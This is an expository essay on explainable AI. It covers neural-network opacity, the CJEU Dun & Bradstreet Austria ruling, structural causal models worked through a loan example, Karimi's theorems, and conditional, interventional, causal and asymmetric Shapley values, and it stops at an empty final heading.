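# Explaining AI Decisions Through Causes and Simplicity

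## What does it mean to make an AI decision intelligible?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that studies how to tell people why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a particular output. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, and hospitals use it to help read scans. Applicants and patients often want a reason for the output, and so do the doctors and officials who must decide whether to act on it. One proposal is that a good explanation names the causes of the decision. Another is that it is simple or elegant, meaning it relies on few principles or postulates few things.

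People wanted reasons for AI decisions before modern machine learning. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-coded rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Because people had written those rules, there was a reason behind each one. For most of today's systems, engineers instead choose a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit the training data. The resulting function is the trained model.

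### Why knowing every weight is not enough

Some companies keep their AI models secret, but publishing a model doesn't make its decisions intelligible. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI put all 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model online for anyone to download, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Reading them all at one weight per second, without sleeping, would take about 89,000 years.

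Such a reader would also learn very little. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, argues that the calculations inside such models are too numerous to follow and have no easily understandable meaning. The lack of meaning is the more serious problem. A person with a question about a company's accounts can find the right cell among a million because each one is labelled, but a weight in a neural network (a model built from layers of simple units, each of which combines signals from units before it) has no label. A weight is a number, such as 0.37, that scales the signal passing from one unit to another, and nobody knows what the units stand for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) traces this to training, because engineers design its rules but not the specific behaviours that emerge from it.

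Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of ignorance in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Prediction opacity means not knowing what real-world patterns the finished function encodes. Learning opacity means not understanding how training arrived at that function. They argue that learning opacity persists even for designers with full access to the training process, partly because small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later. A person turned down by a bank will mostly care about prediction opacity.

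Anyone can read a simple model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, and see how it turns an input into an output. For a model that nobody can read, researchers use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the model's output after training. One such method fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complicated one and that people can inspect instead. Another is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output.

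*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) treats transparency and post hoc explanation as competing notions, and questions the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A person can do that in their head for two inputs, but nobody can for five thousand, many of them overlapping, so whether people can read a model depends on its size as well as its type.

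The distinction matters because the two can go wrong in different ways. A person may misread a rule, but the rule still produced the decision. A post hoc explanation is separate from whatever produced the decision and can misdescribe it. Language models can also produce fluent explanations of their own answers on request. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that these explanations probably don't give direct access to the model's reasons, because the model generates them by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process. Such explanations need checking against the model, just as a surrogate does.

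### Faithfulness, comprehensibility and usefulness

Checking an explanation against the model is a check on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what in fact drove the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical criterion: someone who has seen a faithful explanation should be better at guessing what the model will do with similar inputs. (Forward simulation, in which people predict what an AI will output, applies much the same idea as a test of understanding.)

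Comprehensibility depends on both the explanation and the reader. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a lay reader who understands little of it, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

How useful an explanation is depends on its purpose as well as its reader, so one that helps one person may be worthless to another. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge work on explaining models by the decisions it makes possible outside the research field. They note that a clinician may need to know which features of a case support a diagnosis, whereas a policymaker relies on a summary of how fairly the whole system behaves.

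A credit dispute in Austria shows that an explanation can have some of these qualities without others. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK's finances as too weak. When CK asked for an explanation, the firm replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied information, including a score, that showed CK to have very good credit standing. The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what European data protection law entitles such a person to know.

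"Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it did not help CK work out what to dispute. The Vienna court handling the case also saw clear signs that the firm's information was contrary to the facts, since the firm's actual profiling had found CK unable to afford €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court went to the other extreme and wanted the firm to hand over the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, the exact intervals within which different data get the same value, and a year's worth of scores from the same calculation so that CK could check the rest. This explanation would be faithful, and a specialist could do a lot with it, but most customers could not follow it and so could not use it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible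 explanation.

An explanation that is useful but neither understandable nor accurate is possible, but the example has to be contrived. Suppose the firm had sent CK a page of unexplained reason codes, which its software had drawn from an outdated version of the model. CK cannot understand the codes, and they are wrong. But the firm's complaint form requires codes, so CK copies them in, and by luck this is enough to get the form to a human reviewer, who reverses the refusal.

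Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right as a rule for designing explanations, even if an unfaithful one occasionally helps by luck. European law, as the Court reads it, requires the firm to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can contest the decision. The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in the data would have led to a different result.

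### A loan refusal, step by step

A statement about what would have happened if someone's data had been different is a claim about causes. A small made-up example about a loan shows what such claims involve.

A lender approves an application if 2 × income + savings reaches 100, with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 30 scores 90, so the lender refuses. The applicant's savings also depend on income, through a relationship that is not part of the lender's rule: savings = 0.5 × income + 15. Each extra thousand of income adds five hundred to savings, and the 15 represents everything else that affects this applicant's savings, such as cheap rent or an inheritance. The example is modeled on one in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), which combines a lender's fixed rule on salary and bank balance with the assumption that people save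 30 percent of their salary.

These equations make up a structural causal model, in which each variable has an equation showing how its direct causes and outside factors produce it. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. V contains the variables the model accounts for, here income, savings, the score and the decision. U contains the outside factors. F is the list of equations, one for each variable in V, and P(U) is a probability distribution that describes how common different values of the outside factors are.

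The equations have a direction, from cause to effect. Rearranging one to give income = 2 × savings − 30 is valid algebra, but it would be wrong as a causal claim, because putting money in the bank does not raise a person's pay.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. If a relative gives the applicant 10, savings become 40, which is the intervention do(savings = 40). The savings equation no longer applies, income stays at 30, the score comes to 2 × 30 + 40 = 100, and the lender approves. Learning that some other applicant has savings of 40 is different. If outside factors contribute the same 15 to that person's savings, their income must be 50 and their score 140. Observing savings of 40 therefore provides evidence about income that a gift bringing savings up to 40 does not.

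A counterfactual is a statement of what the outcome would have been in the same case if something had been different. For example, we might ask whether the lender would have approved this applicant if the applicant's income had been 34. Karimi describes the standard way to answer, which has three steps called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction works back from the facts to the outside factors. Here, savings of 30 minus half of an income of 30 leaves 15. Action sets income to 34. Prediction then runs the equations forward with the 15 unchanged, which gives savings of 32 and a score of 68 + 32 = 100, so the lender would have approved the applicant.

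Abduction ties the answer to a particular person. For example, a neighbour might also earn 30 but have savings of only 20. The neighbour's outside factors come to 5, so an income of 34 would have meant savings of 22 and a score of 90. The same four thousand in extra pay would have been enough for the applicant to get a loan, but not for the neighbour.

### The lender's model and the world

If we use the lender's model alone, setting income to 34 and leaving savings at 30, the score is 98 and the lender refuses. The counterfactual above ended in approval, yet both calculations are correct. They differ because the lender's model doesn't change savings when income changes, whereas in the world earning four thousand more adds two thousand to savings.

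*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output and distinguishes these inputs from the true features of the person they describe. The two usually agree, but they can differ. If a clerk mistypes the applicant's savings as 45, the score rises to 105 and the lender approves, although the applicant's finances have not changed.

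So "low savings caused the refusal" is ambiguous. It may mean that the savings figure on the form was too low for the lender's rule. It may also mean that the applicant's lack of savings led to the refusal by way of that figure, and then it makes sense to ask why the savings were so low. Perhaps the applicant lost a better job last year. That could also be a cause of the refusal, even though the lender's form has no box for it.

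People can also find out much more about the model than about the world. Anyone with access to the lender's model can query it with any pair of numbers, including pairs that no real applicant has, and get an exact answer. Janzing and colleagues point out that this requires no knowledge of how the true features affect one another. The savings equation is true by stipulation in the example, but a real lender or regulator would have to estimate it. Karimi notes that an unmeasured common cause can make one variable look like the cause of another, and that even unlimited observations often fit several causal structures equally well. Experiments would help, but few lenders could raise people's incomes at random to measure the effect on their savings.

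Karimi argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise" and that anyone who wants an explanation should first settle which system the question is about. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, while how heavily a lender's rule weighs income is a question about the model. An applicant who wants to know how to get a different decision needs to know something about both, because the rule sets the score to aim for and the world determines how a pay rise or a gift would affect the applicant's score.

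A neural network also fits the definition of a structural causal model, with its layers and outputs as the variables and the input as the outside factor. Anyone who has the weights therefore has the network's full causal structure, which no one has for a real applicant's savings. Karimi acknowledges that people still cannot comprehend billions of low-level parts, and calls for methods that group them into fewer causal variables that people can understand.

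## Must an explanation of an AI decision be causal?

Researchers have proposed so many ways of explaining AI that some now publish surveys of the surveys, but they still disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. They often attribute this to the lack of a correct explanation to compare the methods against. In a 2026 position paper, Karimi argues that the structural causal model of whatever system the question is about is that correct explanation.

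In *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) reviewed 51 papers and found three views of how causality relates to explainable AI. Some researchers regard the absence of causal reasoning as a major flaw in current explanation methods. Others use AI explanations to suggest causal hypotheses about the world, which scientists can then test. A third group thinks that explanation should start from causal tools, and even that having a system's causal model amounts to having explained it. Carloni and colleagues prefer this last view, and Karimi defends a strong version of it. We can't judge how popular the view is from this review, because its search only picked up papers that mention causes in their title, abstract or keywords.

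### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi sorts what people ask about AI into six questions, two each about what, how and why. The table adds a version of each from the loan example. In that example, the lender approves if 2 × income + savings reaches 100, and the applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 30.

| Karimi's question | Loan version | Type |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | How do income and savings vary among applicants? | Observation |
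| What underlying factors generate the data? | What besides income affects people's savings? | Observation |
| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | What happens to the score if someone raises the savings figure by 10? | Intervention |
| How do the model's internal mechanisms work? | What would the lender decide if someone set the score itself to 100? | Intervention |
| Why did the model make this decision? | Why did the lender refuse this applicant? | Counterfactual |
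| Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Why would the lender have approved this applicant at an income of 34? | Counterfactual |

The types come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranges them as a ladder with observation at the bottom and counterfactuals at the top. Information from a lower rung is generally not enough to answer a question on a higher one.

Karimi then states two theorems. According to the sufficiency theorem, anyone with full access to the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely. The theorem assumes no causal loops, no unmeasured common causes, and well-defined outside factors. The proof goes through the questions in turn. The equations and the distribution of outside factors give the distribution of the data, replacing an equation gives the result of an intervention, and abduction, action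 and prediction give the counterfactuals.

According to the necessity theorem, a model that differs from the true model in even one equation, or in the distribution of its outside factors, cannot yield accurate and complete answers to all six questions.

### How much the theorems prove

The necessity theorem assumes that for any two different models under consideration, at least one of the six questions gets different answers. Karimi also defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly reproduces the true model's result. The theorem follows almost immediately from these premises. A rival model differs from the true one, so at least one question gets a different answer, which is inaccurate by definition. The argument uses no facts about AI or about what people need from an explanation.

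The assumption also fails unless we restrict which models we compare. In the loan example, savings = 0.5 × income + 15, where 15 is the applicant's outside factor. We could instead write savings = 0.5 × income + 5 × the outside factor, and give the applicant an outside factor of 3. This changes both the equation and the distribution, but the two models agree about the applicant's savings, score and decision under every intervention and in every counterfactual. Karimi has to exclude such pairs or count them as one model, which is easy enough but builds more of the conclusion into the premises.

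For the applicant, a more serious limitation is that a wrong model may give a wrong answer to only one question, which may not be the one the applicant is asking. Suppose an adviser wrongly believes that income has no effect on savings. The adviser will still predict correctly that a gift of 10 would get the loan approved, and will be wrong only about the effect of a pay rise to 34. An applicant who can get such a gift can safely follow the advice.

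The claim that causal information is sufficient for an explanation has a different problem, because knowing every weight of a neural network does not make its output intelligible. Karimi accepts this and says that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would not help until someone translated it into concepts people use.

Karimi anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that the theorems set a normative ideal, like the Bayes optimal classifier. That classifier always picks the class with the highest true probability, so no other classifier can make fewer errors on average. Nobody has one, but it shows researchers the limit on accuracy.

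I think the comparison with the Bayes optimal classifier only partly works. We can count a classifier's mistakes without referring to the Bayes optimal classifier, so it is informative to learn that no other classifier makes fewer. Karimi's theorems, by contrast, define accuracy as agreement with the true causal model. An independent test would be to change an input and check whether the explanation predicted the new output. Causal models do well on that test, which is a better argument for them than either theorem.

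Karimi's position is also milder than the theorems suggest. In an appendix, Karimi describes structural causal models as one principled framework among several, and concedes elsewhere that explanations based on correlations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies when nobody plans to intervene. For example, an auditor who finds that a lender refuses far more people from one district than another has good reason to investigate, even before knowing why.

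Other researchers give different reasons for the field's troubles. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat explanations as statistics that summarise a very complicated function, and want researchers to think harder about how to interpret them. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) draws on recent conference papers and a survey of practitioners, and blames unclear problems and vague evaluation goals. It reports that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. Finding the true causal model would not by itself lead people to use explanations.

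### Explanations as answers about change

The philosophical case for causal explanation is older than Karimi's and does not depend on the theorems. The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would change under intervention. On Buijsman's summary of this account, explaining why a variable Y has the value y requires a generalisation linking changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give y when an intervention sets X to x, and correctly give a different outcome when an intervention sets X to some other value.

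This explanation passes the test: "The lender approves people with an income of 30 if their savings reach 40, and this applicant's savings are 30." From it, we can correctly infer both the refusal and that the lender would approve the applicant if their savings became 40.

For Woodward, an intervention on X must override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be statistically independent of other causes of Y. A relative's gift can meet these conditions. A pay rise of 20 would also bring the applicant's savings to 40, but it is not an intervention on savings because it also raises the score directly. Gifts would fail too if relatives gave money only to people who already had high incomes.

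In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) uses Woodward's account to argue that all work on interpreting machine learning is causal. Watson imagines an AI system that diagnoses a rare disease in a patient with no outward symptoms. The software company says only that the system is very accurate, which doesn't help the patient decide whether to risk a dangerous treatment. If his doctor lowers only the heart rate in his data and the diagnosis disappears, she has learned something about why the system made it.

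In an older account, due to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, we explain an event by deducing it from a law and some particular facts. But some deductions of this kind aren't explanations. Given the laws of optics and the position of the sun, we can deduce the length of a pole's shadow from the pole's height, but we can also deduce the height from the shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain the height. A deduction can also include irrelevant facts. From the true premises that a lender refuses everyone who scores below 100 on a Tuesday and that an applicant scored 90 on a Tuesday, we can deduce that the applicant was refused, even though the day made no difference. Woodward's account handles both cases, since changing the shadow wouldn't change the pole's height, and the applicant would still have been refused on another day.

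Mechanists explain an event by describing the parts of a system and how their activities produce the event. This is still a causal view, but it requires more than a list of the inputs that matter. Buijsman doubts that a complete mechanistic account of a large network would give much insight, and suggests describing the mechanism more coarsely, in terms of things like the training data and the number of layers.

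The unifying account, which Philip Kitcher defended, departs furthest from causes. Kitcher thought that science explains by deriving many facts from the same pattern of argument, as physicists do when they use Newton's laws to derive the motions of both falling objects and planets. The lender's rule unifies thousands of decisions in this way. It also explains why the lender never refuses anyone with an income of 50 or more: twice 50 is already 100, and savings can't be negative. This explanation is arithmetic, and people can follow it without imagining an intervention.

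Interventionists such as Woodward can accept that some explanations are non-causal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, which he co-wrote. Philosophers disagree about this even in physics. Frisch writes in *Causal Explanation in Physics* that some hold that no explanations in physics are causal, some that all are, and others that there are both kinds.

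### Does a list of weights explain anything?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable by the standards philosophers apply to the rest of science. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density. To explain one classification by deduction, we list the network's structure, its weights and the numbers that make up the image, add the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable class, and derive the result.

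The list would be enormous, but Erasmus and colleagues think complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, not less of an explanation. A deduction with a million premises can still be valid, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. They set Woodward's account aside because it requires explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", which they consider a separate question from whether something can be explained at all.

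In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was. If an explanation has to be a true account that someone can state, Páez thinks the thesis is false because nobody can give such an account for these networks, and offers several reasons.

One objection to the deductive version is that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes a single object. This objection seems good to me.

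Another objection, that nobody can verify the weights, applies only to outsiders who lack the model's file. Many different settings would predict equally well, so the training data don't determine the weights, but anyone with the file can read which setting it contains.

Páez also denies that a network's calculations are causes. The mechanist accounts that Erasmus and colleagues use require physical processes, and the numbers passing between artificial neurons are mathematical. But a computer has to store those numbers physically, and an engineer who overwrites one while the network is running can change the output, which is all that Woodward's account requires. Páez suggests that a counterfactual account like Woodward's would have been a more natural choice, but warns that it has its own problems.

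Both sides agree that a doctor who received the list of weights would not understand the classification. For Páez, understanding a system means being able to use what one knows about it, for example to repair it or to work out what would happen if something were different. Páez borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, in which a student correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but knows nothing about the greenhouse effect, and so doesn't understand why carbon dioxide causes warming. A loan applicant who is told "Your savings were too low" is in much the same position, unable to tell whether another thousand or another fifty thousand would be enough.

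### Meanings, reasons and contrasts

Some useful answers to "why?" do not name a cause of the decision. For example, a patient who asks why the network called her breast tissue "dense" may want to know what the word means, in which case she needs a definition rather than a list of influential pixels.

People also ask why a decision was made when they want a justification for it. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that medicine often manages without explanations, citing the fact that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Buijsman replies that those doctors could still justify prescribing it with other reasons, such as its having worked for patients with similar symptoms.

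The causes of an AI decision, too, can differ from the reasons that would justify it. "Your postcode lowered your score" might accurately explain what caused a refusal but be a very poor justification for it. A lender could also offer a good reason that played no part in the decision. Someone contesting a refusal therefore needs a causal explanation of it, and needs to know whether the cause was a good reason.

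Contrasts are easier to reconcile with causes, because the contrast determines which causes to mention. Buijsman recounts how the philosopher Peter Lipton asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, and the boy said that he was full. This explained why he had thrown the food instead of eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he hadn't left it on his plate. Similarly, an applicant who asks why the lender refused her instead of approving her needs to know her score, but if she asks why it refused her instead of offering a smaller loan, she may need to know that the lender offers only one size of loan.

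Karimi discusses a more technical objection, that structural equations are a poor fit for how people think. People understand physical events through objects and forces, and ask questions like "what if this object hadn't been there?" Suppose a self-driving car brakes for a cyclist, and a causal model of the scene has variables for the cyclist's position and speed. Neither variable has a value that represents the cyclist's absence. Someone could add a variable for the cyclist's presence, but would then have to decide what the car's sensors would have detected in the cyclist's place.

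One response is to add simpler, higher-level models through causal abstraction, though critics think explanations may need different tools altogether, perhaps from cognitive science. The objection applies to one way of writing down causal models. The question about the missing cyclist is still about what would have happened, so it gives little support to the idea that explanations can do without causes.

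### Learning causes from data

If good explanations often depend on causes, researchers need to find those causes. For questions about the AI model alone, they can do this by querying the model, without worrying about hidden common causes, if it meets three conditions that Watson gives: it is not retrained during the study, it always gives the same output for the same input, and querying it takes few resources.

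A finding about a model may not hold for the world. Watson describes a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The records supported this because doctors had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention saved lives. Asthma did lower the model's predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia and sent these patients home would have put them in danger.

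*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that causal methods do not automatically fix such problems, because every causal claim rests on assumptions about hidden causes, measurement and the type of model, and these are hard to satisfy when there are many variables. This warning is apt for claims about the world, but it applies less to a model that meets Watson's conditions, because every query to such a model is an experiment.

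Hidden common causes are the most familiar difficulty. Suppose people's income is family wealth plus other influences, their savings are family wealth plus different influences, and income itself has no effect on savings. If all three components vary independently and by the same amount, half of the variation in income comes from family wealth, so a line fitted to the data will show savings rising by 0.5 for each extra unit of income.

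This is the same slope as in the loan example, but using it here to predict the effect of a pay rise would be wrong. A rise to 34 would leave the applicant's savings at 30, and the lender would still refuse. The statistician can't tell from data on income and savings alone which situation the applicant is in.

Different causal graphs can fit the same data, even when every relevant variable has been measured. Suppose education affects income, and income affects savings. Education and savings will then be associated across the population, but not among people with the same income. We would see the same pattern if savings affected income and income affected education, or if income affected both education and savings.

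Data can rule out some graphs. If education and savings each affected income and had no other connection, they would be unrelated across the whole population. Karimi's appendix lists this arrangement among those that can produce a similar association, but this one does so only among people with similar incomes. To choose among the remaining graphs, researchers need experiments or outside knowledge, such as the fact that most people finish their education before they start saving.

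The number of possible causal graphs also grows very fast as variables are added. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and ten allow more than four quintillion. To check whether two variables are related when the others are held fixed, researchers need enough people who match on all the others. Ten yes-or-no variables to match on give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Researchers can reduce the data they need by assuming that effects are linear, or that each variable has few direct causes, but then the answer depends on those assumptions.

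Karimi advises working with partial causal models, building in what experts already know, and checking how much the answer changes when the model does. In the loan example, an adviser might not know whether an extra thousand of income adds five hundred to the applicant's savings or nothing. If it adds nothing, the applicant needs an income of 35, because 2 × 35 + 30 = 100. If it adds five hundred, an income of 35 gives a score of 102.5. The adviser can therefore tell the applicant that 35 is enough, without knowing which causal model is true.

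## Do feature attributions say what caused a decision?

A lender that explains a refusal may send the applicant a feature attribution, a list of the inputs with a number for each. For data in tables, such as loan forms, these numbers are usually Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide winnings among players who win together. In a feature attribution, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee made Shapley values popular for explaining AI with SHAP, a method they published in 2017.

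Whether a list of feature attributions gives the causes of a decision, as readers naturally assume, depends on a step in the calculation that the list doesn't show.

### Dividing up a score

Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 35, in thousands. The rule is 2 × income + savings, so the average score is 115. The applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 30 scores 90, so the difference from the average to divide between the two inputs is −25 points.

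We first give every set of inputs a value, v. This is the score we would expect if we knew only those inputs for this applicant and filled in the rest from applicants in general. If we know nothing, v is 115. If we know only the income, v is 2 × 30 + 35 = 95, and if we know only the savings, it is 2 × 40 + 30 = 110. If we know both, it is 90.

Next we reveal the inputs one at a time and record how much each one changes v. Revealing income first takes v from 115 to 95 (−20), and then revealing savings takes it to 90 (−5). Each input changes v by the same amount in the other order. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders, so it is −20 for income and −5 for savings.

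The order makes no difference here because the lender's rule only adds. It does matter for a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.5. When the output is 1, revealing the first input leaves the average at 0.5, and revealing the second raises it to 1, so the second input gets the full 0.5. Averaging over both orders gives each input 0.25. Yet changing either input alone would take the output from 1 to 0, so a Shapley value is not always the effect of changing an input.

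For n inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is what i adds once we know the inputs in S. Ten inputs form 1,024 sets and thirty form more than a billion, so software often has to estimate the sum.

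Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total, an input that never changes v gets zero, and two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal credit. Finally, if we add two games together, each input's credit in the combined game is the sum of its credits in the two. All four conditions are about v, and none determines how to fill in the inputs we don't know.

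### Filling in the missing inputs

When we knew only the applicant's income, we filled in savings of 35, the average for everyone. But applicants who earn 30 have lower savings, averaging 30 if the savings equation from the loan example holds for all applicants and the outside factors average 15 and are unrelated to income. Filling in 30 would lower v from 95 to 90.

Janzing and colleagues show how much this matters with a very small model. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, are always equal, and are either both 0 or both 1 with equal chance. The model outputs x1 and does not use x2. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference to explain is 0.5.

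One approach is to condition on the known input, filling in the missing one from cases that match it. If x2 is 1, then x1 must be 1 as well, so the expected output is 1. Knowing only x1 also gives 1. Whichever input we reveal first gets the whole 0.5, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25, half the credit, even though the model never uses x2.

The alternative is to intervene on the model's inputs. We set x2 to 1 and draw x1 from its usual distribution, regardless of x2. The expected output stays at 0.5, so x2 adds nothing, whether we set it before or after x1. x1 therefore gets an attribution of 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

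Researchers call the first kind conditional or observational Shapley values, and the second kind interventional or marginal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning, but because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the inputs as independent. Others, including Kjersti Aas and colleagues, later developed closer approximations of the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues argued that the original approximation was right and that the later work made SHAP worse. They reasoned that changing x2 on a form does not change x1 on the form, however closely the two are related in the world.

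The main objection to intervening is that it produces impossible inputs. To calculate the interventional values, we have to run the model with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, which never occur together. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where the procedure can create a husband who has never married. The model had no such people to learn from, so its output for them may be meaningless.

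Suppose a second model outputs x2 instead of x1. The two models agree on every case that can occur, and the conditional values are 0.25 for each feature in both models. Interventional values give all the credit to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second. An auditor who wants to know which box on the form the software reads needs to know about that difference, but a scientist who trained the model only to learn about the data can treat it as an accident of training.

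### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that the choice should depend on the application, and ran a test for each side.

In the loan test, a model was trained to predict default. Each applicant's features were ranked by interventional Shapley value and, separately, by conditional Shapley value. Up to ten features were then set to their averages, one after another, in the order of each ranking. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much more than following the conditional one.

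That result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the prediction changes when the feature is moved to the average. The test also left out any effect of one feature on another, such as the effect of income on savings. Chen and colleagues concluded that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this conclusion reflects an unstated preference for explaining models over data.

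The other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them, so the right answer was known. The model was a lasso, which is linear and tends to keep one of a group of correlated inputs and drop the others. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes. If the lasso had dropped a true cause and kept a gene correlated with it, conditioning shared the credit between them. This is useful for choosing which genes to test next, but a gene can get credit only because it is correlated with a cause.

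Conditional values can even give credit to a feature that is not an input. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index still received credit because it is correlated with inputs the model used. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect bias, since a lender that leaves a sensitive feature off its form may still use other features that are correlated with it.

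### Bringing in causes from the world

Conditional and interventional values both ignore which feature causes which. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed a version that takes this into account. To fill in the missing features, they imagine setting the known ones in the world and letting the effects follow. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 makes x1 equal 1 too, so each gets 0.25. If x1 causes x2, setting x2 doesn't change x1, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

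Frye and colleagues had already proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditioning but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Inputs that change v equally therefore no longer have to get equal credit. If x2 causes x1, x2 always comes first and gets the whole 0.5.

The table gives the credit for x1 and then for x2.

| Version | x2 causes x1 | x1 causes x2 | Something else causes both |
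|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Causal | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In the loan example, income affects savings. Setting income to 30 first lowers expected savings to 30 and the expected score from 115 to 90, so income contributes −25 and savings contribute 0. If savings are set first, they contribute −5 and income contributes −20. The causal values average the two orders, giving −22.5 for income and −2.5 for savings. Heskes and colleagues can split the income value into a direct effect of −20 and an indirect effect of −2.5 through savings. The asymmetric values are −25 for income and 0 for savings, because the applicant's savings are what we would expect at that income.

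Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On both October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Interventional values explain the two predictions almost identically, mostly by temperature, even though 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Causal values divide the credit between season and temperature, which the researchers consider the most natural explanation.

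Frye and colleagues applied their method to a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small conditional value. But when they put age, sex, race and native country before the other features, sex had the largest asymmetric value, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. An investigator looking for discrimination would want to know this, but interventional values would not show it if the model used only those later features.

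Asymmetric values also have problems. In the last column of the table, x2 gets credit even though changing it would not affect x1. Heskes and colleagues also point out that adding a causal link of zero strength can make the values jump. In the model that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, declaring that x1 comes before x2 changes the credit from 0.25 each to 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

Causal values are only as reliable as the causal knowledge behind them. *shapr* (2025) describes software that calculates both kinds. The user has to supply at least a partial causal order, and for causal values must also say whether features that share a place in that order have hidden common causes. A lender can calculate interventional values from its own model and records, but to use causal values it would also have to defend these claims about its applicants' lives.

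Sometimes causal values do not exist. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), the features are an applicant's gender, their credit, and whether they failed a check that only people with bad credit can fail. To find the value of the failed check alone, we set that feature and let credit vary, which produces applicants who have good credit but failed the check. The model is not defined for these applicants, so we can't complete the sum needed for the value.

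### Matching the version to the question

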